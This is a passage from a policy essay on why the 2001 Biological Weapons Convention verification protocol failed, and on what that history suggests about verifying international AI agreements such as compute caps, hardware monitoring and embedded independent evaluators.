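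Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, gave the reasons in a speech printed in full in USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). He said that the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of facilities that could be relevant to the treaty, and that they changed constantly. States would declare an almost random selection of them, and inspectors would visit a random selection of those. He said most visits would take place in countries with large biological industries, which were the least likely to be making weapons. American officials had also considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not produce reliable information, so Mahley refused to propose amendments.

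Mahley also argued that the visits would do harm. The layout of a production line might reveal how a company kept its costs down, and the line's capacity might reveal the size of the company's market. The United States had the largest declared biodefence programme and therefore the most military information to lose. A site that used its right to keep inspectors out of a room would look guilty, and a rival could exploit the suspicion. He also refused to trade away export controls.

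Supporters had modelled the protocol on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and has its own inspectorate. That treaty also judges chemicals by their purpose, but its inspectors can compare the amounts a plant makes, uses and ships, above set thresholds such as 30 tonnes a year for some chemicals. An inventory of stored germs proves very little, because germs multiply. *U.S. Government Concerns With A Compliance Protocol* (Brown, 2021), a presentation by a US Commerce Department official, notes that an *E. coli* bacterium weighs about a picogram and can divide every 15 minutes. At that rate, and with unlimited food, one cell would become a kilogram in about twelve and a half hours. Plants that make the ingredients of chemical weapons are also fewer and easier to recognise, because the materials are toxic and corrosive. The American objection to copying the chemical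 treaty was therefore sound, though it counts more against routine accounting than against challenge inspections.

Barbara Hatch Rosenberg, who led work on the protocol at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), answered most of these points in *Allergic Reaction*, shortly before the speech. She accused the United States of complaining about weaknesses it had put into the text. American negotiators had insisted on loopholes for biodefence sites, opposed declaring production plants other than vaccine plants, and secured the ban on sampling. She also quoted Mahley's testimony to Congress from September 2000, in which he said that more transparency could "complicate the efforts of countries to cheat" and that the effect on American facilities should be manageable. Ten months later, under a new president, he told delegates in Geneva that the protocol would do little to deter anyone. He had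 always denied that it could verify the treaty, but he had changed his position on its usefulness.

Other governments had reservations too. In May, China, Cuba, Iran, Pakistan and three others had asked to return to the rolling text, which contained a thousand disputes. Japan called Tóth's text insufficient but the most realistic one available. Mahley said that even in the final week one delegation wanted to delete the protection of commercial secrets, and there was a demand to dissolve export control regimes. So the talks might have failed even without the American speech. But India wanted only limited changes, and Iran, Cuba and China had all just said they were ready to work towards an agreement, though the United States ended the negotiation before anyone could find out whether they meant it.

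### How good inspections had to be

Much of the argument was about the purpose of inspections. Alan Zelicoff, a US delegate until 1999, writes in *An Impractical Protocol* that by the American standard, verification measures had to have at least a 50% chance of identifying a violation before anyone deployed or used the weapons. Supporters wanted something more modest. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), an editorial in the Harvard Sussex bulletin, described the aim as making any government that considered cheating less certain it could hide the work.

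The same inspections can meet one standard and fail the other. If they raised a single secret site's risk of discovery from 5% to 20%, the penalty needed to deter cheating would fall from 20 times the gain to five times. That could change a government's decision, but the inspections would still miss four out of five such sites and so fail the American test.

Rosenberg cites an argument from Douglas MacEachin, formerly of the CIA, that visits could make a weapons programme riskier to run even if they found no weapons. A government would prefer to hide its programme inside a commercial plant, which gives it an excuse to buy the equipment. If inspectors might visit that plant, the government has to build a secret one, which costs more and looks worse if anyone finds it. The Soviet Union's reliance on civilian cover supports this argument.

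Mahley, however, denied that the composite text met even the lower standard, and the United States had some evidence for his view from mock inspections it ran from 1994 to 1996. Inspectors unfamiliar with the sites visited vaccine plants, university laboratories and biodefence sites. Only investigations of an alleged attack could settle whether there had been a violation. Zelicoff writes that after the more general visits, the inspectors trusted a legal site less than before. Vaccine production looks much like weapons production until the weapon is filled, and laboratories seldom keep central records of their germs, so honest declarations contained errors that looked like lies. Brown reports a similar result from a trial at a government-owned site, where the visitors grew most suspicious of the areas they could not enter.

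Other countries reported 12 trial visits to the negotiators, and by Rosenberg's account every one concluded that visits would increase confidence and that sites could protect their secrets. Most of those countries were American allies that favoured the protocol, while the American government, which ran its own trials, doubted it. The allies' trials are easier to assess in one respect, because the negotiators received reports on them, whereas the United States submitted no official report on its own. By Zelicoff's account, a member of the National Security Council staff held the American results back until late in the talks. The American findings also concern legal sites, so they are evidence of how often visits raise false suspicions but little evidence of how often visits would expose a real weapons plant.

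Under an arrangement with Moscow, American and British officials visited four suspected sites in the Soviet Union in 1991 and four more in Russia in 1993 and 1994. Their hosts kept them out of the areas they most wanted to see, and the arrangement had ended by 1996. A government that controls access can therefore frustrate a visit, as it could have done under the composite text. The visitors learned something from the refusals, but nobody had agreed on what should follow from them.

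Meselson thinks a bad protocol could be worse than none. He told Statecraft that if critics could convincingly call it useless, people would conclude that cheating was easy. This is close to the American argument, although in 2001 the bulletin he edited supported the approach that Washington rejected. Its editorial asked what the United States would do instead about the Russian military laboratories that had once worked on weapons, and how it would convince others that its own secret defence work was legal. Without a protocol, the United States had no good answer to either. The composite text would probably have been worth having for its challenge investigations and for making commercial cover harder to use. The random visits are harder to defend, because most would have been to countries that few people suspected.

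### What the drug companies wanted

Meselson blames the failure on the American drug industry's trade association, PhRMA. He told Statecraft that PhRMA was brand new, assumed visits would be bad for business and, as far as he knew, never consulted any chief executives. As evidence, he cites a conversation over lunch on Martha's Vineyard with Roy Vagelos, the former head of Merck, who said, "We would welcome verification!" Vagelos explained that a drug's price has little to do with the cost of making it, so a competitor would gain little from seeing the factory. He said the secrets were in the research laboratories, which he would not have opened.

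This is weak evidence about the industry. Vagelos had retired from Merck in 1994, and the lunch took place after the United States had left the talks. PhRMA had existed since 1958, at first under another name, and companies did take part in forming its position. In August 2000, Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues published *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*, a joint paper for PhRMA and the FAS. One of them was a senior director of vaccine manufacturing at Merck. They wrote that the industry supported yearly declarations and challenge investigations but opposed all other visits, because the risk to its secrets and reputation outweighed the value of such visits.

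The industry had held this position for some time. During the Clinton administration, the heads of PhRMA and two other trade bodies wrote to the White House, calling clarification visits "low-threshold challenge inspections". According to Lisa Seachrist, who reported on the letter for the trade publication BioWorld, the companies reasoned that a visit would bring the bad publicity of an accusation, though something as trivial as a wrong count of fermenters might trigger it. They also argued that routine visits with advance notice would catch nobody, since a guilty plant could flush its pipes with bleach. A badly handled Russian visit to a Pfizer plant in Indiana in 1994, part of the same arrangement with Moscow, had already made the industry wary.

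Meselson may still be right that better preparation would have changed some minds. The chemical industry had helped design inspections for the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Monsanto and DuPont lent staff to the negotiators. Rosenberg notes that European drug companies worked with their governments on the protocol, and American plants already admitted Food and Drug Administration inspectors. After the talks collapsed, CSIS, a Washington research institute, found more than a dozen senior people from the American industry willing to plan trial inspections.

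But industry opposition alone cannot explain the American decision. The companies would have accepted declarations and challenge investigations, but the government rejected the entire text. The Pentagon and the CIA had secret biodefence research to protect, which gave them their own reasons to keep inspectors out.

### After the collapse

The other governments could have finished the protocol without the United States, but they had no plan for doing so, and Japan said American participation was imperative. The delegates spent the remaining weeks trying to write a report. The United States would not let the report name the country responsible, or even mention "one delegation". The delegates gave up in the early hours of 18 August, unable to agree on a one-paragraph report. The Ad Hoc Group has not met since, though nobody has cancelled its mandate.

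For two decades the parties mostly avoided discussing verification. In December 2022 they set up a working group to strengthen the convention, with compliance and verification on its agenda. It aimed to finish by the end of 2025 but is still at work, with a session in December 2026. Revill and colleagues had proposed a new expert study, modeled on VEREX, of techniques that hardly existed in 2001, such as tracing a germ's origin from its genes. They also wanted agreed procedures for voicing suspicions and more staff for the treaty, which then had only three.

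In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by pioneering an AI verification system. He did not explain how it would work. Software that sorts through declarations, scientific papers and trade records might help with the problem Mahley described, that there are far too many sites for inspectors to visit, but it could not get inspectors into a locked laboratory. Revill and colleagues had warned in 2022 that even the best technology would be of little use unless states agreed on when and how to apply it, and the parties have been unable to agree on that since 1995.

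## What the Convention does and does not show about AI agreements

People who propose international limits on AI often look to older arms treaties for guidance, but they draw conflicting lessons from the BWC and want different agreements. Some want a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Others want a cap on training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models, or a shared duty to test models for danger. The BWC is a better guide to some of these agreements than to others.

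### Three lessons from one treaty

In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compared the BWC with four other arrangements, including the inspection systems for nuclear and chemical weapons. They concluded that verification is essential. They argued that inspectors made the nuclear and chemical treaties work, and that the lack of inspectors under the BWC let the Soviet Union run a secret programme of more than 50,000 people. They expect AI to need strong checks because it could be so strategically valuable.

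Their own cases complicate this. An Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and international inspectors confirmed it afterwards. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons, while Russia protected it in the Security Council. Russia also stopped admitting American nuclear inspectors. Inspections in these cases produced evidence of the kind outsiders lacked about Sverdlovsk for thirteen years, but they could not make a government comply. A verified BWC was also not an option in 1972, when neither superpower wanted inspectors. The history gives stronger support to the claim that verification helps than to the claim that a treaty is worthless without it.

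*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) uses an Uppsala University database of 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021. Nearly 40% had no oversight of any kind. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. Wan and colleagues warn that if military AI follows the path of the BWC, states will sign treaties and report voluntarily, and nobody will check whether they comply. These figures cover how common unchecked agreements are, but not how well states kept them.

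Wan and colleagues' remedy also relies less on inspectors than one would expect. They recommend copying the Oslo Process of 2007 for autonomous weapons, because the UN talks on those weapons needed consensus. In the Oslo Process, willing states set a deadline, allowed voting so that no country had a veto, and wrote a treaty against cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China are not among its 111 signatories, but Wan and colleagues credit the treaty with making the use of cluster munitions more damaging to a country's reputation. The Science Diplomat reported that in November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, countries at the UN talks agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons but left open whether the rules would be binding.

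In the 2019 Future of Life Institute interview, Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who heads the institute, told Meselson that anyone at MIT who secretly tried to make biological weapons would struggle to persuade a single biology student to help. Tegmark argued that a similar stigma against lethal autonomous weapons could be powerful even if nobody could verify a ban perfectly. Meselson said this made "perfect sense". Finke (2026) also relies on reputation in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Finke imagines a cap on training runs among the NATO countries and China, which cannot shut down one another's computers, and assumes that they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. This assumption about enforcement is deliberately pessimistic, and Finke does not test whether concern for reputation would be enough to prevent violations.

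The Soviet programme fits this argument poorly because it had no trouble finding staff. Stigma works best on people who can refuse a job and talk about it afterwards. In 2025, an interviewer at dig.watch told Meselson that the norm against biological weapons drew much of its strength from stigma. Meselson agreed, but asked who "we" were, since some people at Fort Detrick had thought their work marvellous and patriotic.

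An AI agreement would have even less stigma to draw on. A student who would refuse to grow anthrax might gladly train a larger model. Finke's cap is also meant to loosen as the danger recedes, whereas the BWC has no end date. It is hard to build a taboo around something that is meant to be allowed later. A permanent ban on autonomous weapons would fit Tegmark's argument better.

James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute, doubts that the comparison is useful at all. He argues that AI is not a weapon, though it can improve existing weapons and perhaps create new ones. He would deal with this by amending existing treaties, such as the BWC. He calls proposals for an AI agreement premature because governments do not yet share a view of the danger, China and Russia seem unwilling to discuss it seriously, and nobody understands AI well enough to set limits that would last.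 This is a good objection to treating all of AI as a class of weapons. It is weaker against a cap on training runs, which governments could define without deciding whether a model is a weapon, although lasting limits would still be hard to set.

Meselson was also cautious. When Tegmark asked him what the BWC could teach those who want to ban autonomous weapons, he replied that treaties on war between robots might be much harder to get, and added, "I haven't thought about it." Later he said that biological and chemical weapons break with the rest of the history of war because they work by disease and poison, whereas autonomous weapons still strike a blow and belong to a continuous development from the fist through stones, arrows and bullets to drones. He was not sure that anyone could stop a development with no obvious break. Tegmark conceded that it would be harder to decide where to draw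 the line.

### Where the comparison holds

The BWC's value as a guide to AI agreements depends on how much states want the technology, whether outsiders can find forbidden work and tell it from permitted work, and how much harm a single hidden violator could do.

Meselson had an unusually easy task because biological weapons had few powerful supporters in the American military. He told the Future of Life Institute that the office for chemical and biological weapons seldom had anyone above the rank of colonel, while the artillery and the infantry had generals to speak for them. AI has powerful supporters. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes partnerships between defence contractors and the leading AI companies, and private firms are competing for the commercial gains. American officials said that a country that cheated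 on a biological weapons ban would gain little. Nobody can say the same of advanced AI, so the BWC is a poor precedent for an unverified cap on training.

States can reach an agreement even on a technology they strongly want. They wanted nuclear weapons far more than biological ones, and many still accepted international inspectors. Finke attributes this to a widespread belief that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. Governments might accept inspections of AI too, but on Finke's account they are unlikely to do so unless they come to fear it as much.

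Some narrower bans might resemble the BWC more closely. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each country could benefit if its adversaries kept humans in control of their military systems, because fully autonomous ones would be more dangerous to everyone. This argument appeals to self-interest, as did Meselson's argument that America should not pioneer a cheap weapon. Tegmark noted that people now praise autonomous weapons for being cheap, and Meselson agreed that he saw some similarity, since even one in the hands of a terrorist could do harm. But armed forces that expect to win battles with autonomous weapons will be harder to persuade to accept a ban than those that never wanted anthrax.

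Forbidden work is hard to tell from permitted work in both biology and AI. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that a fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological agents, whereas a missile silo is hard to mistake for anything else. A building full of AI chips is more like the fermenter, because the same machines can serve medical research, a commercial chatbot or military planning. With autonomous weapons, the difference may be a software setting that determines whether a drone waits for human approval.

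Proposals to cap AI training are meant to avoid the question of purpose by limiting the number of operations, which an inspector can in principle check. The most detailed is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that considers superintelligent AI likely to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Some well-known models already exceed the upper limit, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train.

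The disadvantage of a numerical limit on computation is that, unlike the BWC's general purpose criterion, it goes out of date as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall to a third every year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need 10^22 in a little over four years, since 3^4.2 is about 100, and its makers would no longer need permission. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods. But this brings back much of the BWC's problem, because inspectors would again have to judge the purpose of a scientist's work.

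Large AI training runs are easier to detect than secret biological weapons work, at least for now. The largest use thousands of specialised chips for months, along with a great deal of power and cooling, so outsiders have much more to look for than they would with a secret anthrax plant. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares the chips to nuclear material because they are expensive, countable and from a concentrated supply chain. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, reports an argument that checking AI could become about as manageable as checking nuclear weapons if governments concentrate on hardware and develop the methods in time.

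This advantage is shrinking. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design used in today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Its example is the price of getting answers from a finished model, so training clusters are not necessarily shrinking at that rate. But the falling price of answers still matters for a cap on training because, as Daley notes, a model can gain new abilities by computing for longer when it answers, without a new training run.

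A finished model is also a file that people can copy, so counting models would prove as little as counting stored germs.

The Soviet Union's secret biological arsenal did not let it dominate other countries, but Scher and colleagues think that one superintelligent system built anywhere could end humanity. If they are right, a treaty has to stop the first violation before training ends, and Meselson's deterrent, a heavy penalty after exposure, would come too late. Daley likewise says that a verification system gives information but no warning if it finds a forbidden training run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

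If progress is more gradual, a hidden run might bring only a temporary lead (Finke puts the current American lead over China at about seven months). Other countries could then catch up with a violator and punish it, so imperfect checks would be worth much more. We cannot tell from the history of the BWC which of these is true, because it depends on what very advanced AI could do.

### What AI inspectors would check

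*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a country used its declared computers as it said and that it has no undeclared ones. The report describes six methods, each of which could in principle work on its own.

Three of the methods use hardware. Security features inside the chips could record what the chips do. Devices on the network could intercept the data that passes between chips and compare it with the declared work. Sensors could measure a data centre's electricity use, and inspectors would use this to estimate how much computing it had done. Inspectors would also rerun parts of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. If the results differed, or if the declared work fell well short of the estimated total, they would have reason to suspect that something was hidden.

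The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They are available now, whereas many of the hardware devices do not exist or have not been seriously tested. Baker and colleagues admit that a determined state could probably get round the hardware methods until much more research is done, and that whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Even perfect checks would show only that a country had obeyed a technical rule, which might be the wrong rule. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also concludes that interviews and whistleblowers would be critical if governments needed verification soon. It adds that monitoring every use of a finished model would be difficult and might require new or modified chips.

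The methods ready today for verifying an AI agreement are largely the ones that exposed the Soviet programme, which they did not do until 1989. Under the BWC, informers had to flee their country to be safe. An AI agreement could improve on that record by protecting informers and giving inspectors a right to interview staff, though these measures alone would not make loyal staff talk.

Scher and colleagues would combine most of these methods. Governments would find existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and move every large group of them into monitored buildings. A group counts as large if it exceeds the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would at first have continuous access to the chips, and states could demand challenge inspections elsewhere. Interviews would help enforce the limits on research, since perhaps only thousands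 or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a new approach to AI that needed far less computing power would defeat the scheme. If present trends continued, even home computers could eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those.

They also say that the political will does not exist, and propose to start with confidence-building measures and add stricter ones later. The BWC's own confidence-building measures have never led to binding inspections, which is some reason to worry about this plan.

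Daley warns that the records that prove a country is complying may also reveal how fast it can mobilise computing power and how its best laboratory organises its work, a problem the negotiators of 2001 would have recognised. AI makes this worse, because the software that helps inspectors find a forbidden run can also extract secrets from innocuous data. A state that fears this will hand over less, which leaves its rival less certain and more inclined to demand access. Daley wants monitoring systems that separate the proof of compliance from everything else and let the inspected country check what they collected, but acknowledges that it is still conjecture whether such a system could withstand a hostile government.

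Technical progress would not settle how much checking is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley notes that no seismologist had produced either number. Each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could tolerate, as was the American standard for BWC inspections. Opponents of an AI agreement will be able to present any imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify the agreement.

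To limit this, Daley proposes that rival countries test monitoring methods together before committing to positions. The BWC talks support the idea, since the United States and its allies could argue only from their separate trials.

### The Paris Call and the evaluators at Anthropic

Current agreements are a long way from these proposals. On 9 November 2026 the office of the French president, Emmanuel Macron, published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), also available as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). It states that no country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised mechanisms for shutting systems down, to alert one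 another to serious incidents, and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call lacked teeth. It has no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

The BWC's enforcement is also weak, but the treaty contains a definite prohibition. When Yeltsin admitted what the Soviet Union had done, nobody could argue that the treaty allowed it. Under the Paris Call, a company that skips outside testing can say that testing was not appropriate, and there is no deadline for signatories to miss. Tegmark's argument needs a rule clear enough for someone to be caught breaking it, and the Paris Call mostly does not supply one. It could still be a useful first step if the signatories write down what they will test, by when, and which results would make them stop.

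A kind of inspection has begun without a treaty. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. They can also be compared to the resident safety officers whom Meselson and his colleagues wanted laboratories to exchange in 1991, though Anthropic does not make that comparison.

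In both cases an outsider stays long enough to learn what normal work looks like, which a visitor on a two-day tour cannot do. Staff also have time to decide whether to trust the outsider. Meselson told dig.watch that inspectors threaten a cheat partly because an employee may take one of them aside, perhaps in the toilets, and mention something. He thought this possibility alone would worry the people in charge.

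The differences are large, however. The safety officers would have come from other countries, including rivals, under an arrangement between governments. METR's staff are at Anthropic because the company invited them, and they can report only on that company, so neither Washington nor Beijing can learn from them what the other is doing. Their presence does weaken one objection from 2001, that a firm with valuable secrets cannot safely admit outsiders. Anthropic has admitted some, though it has yet to admit any who work for a competitor or a foreign government.
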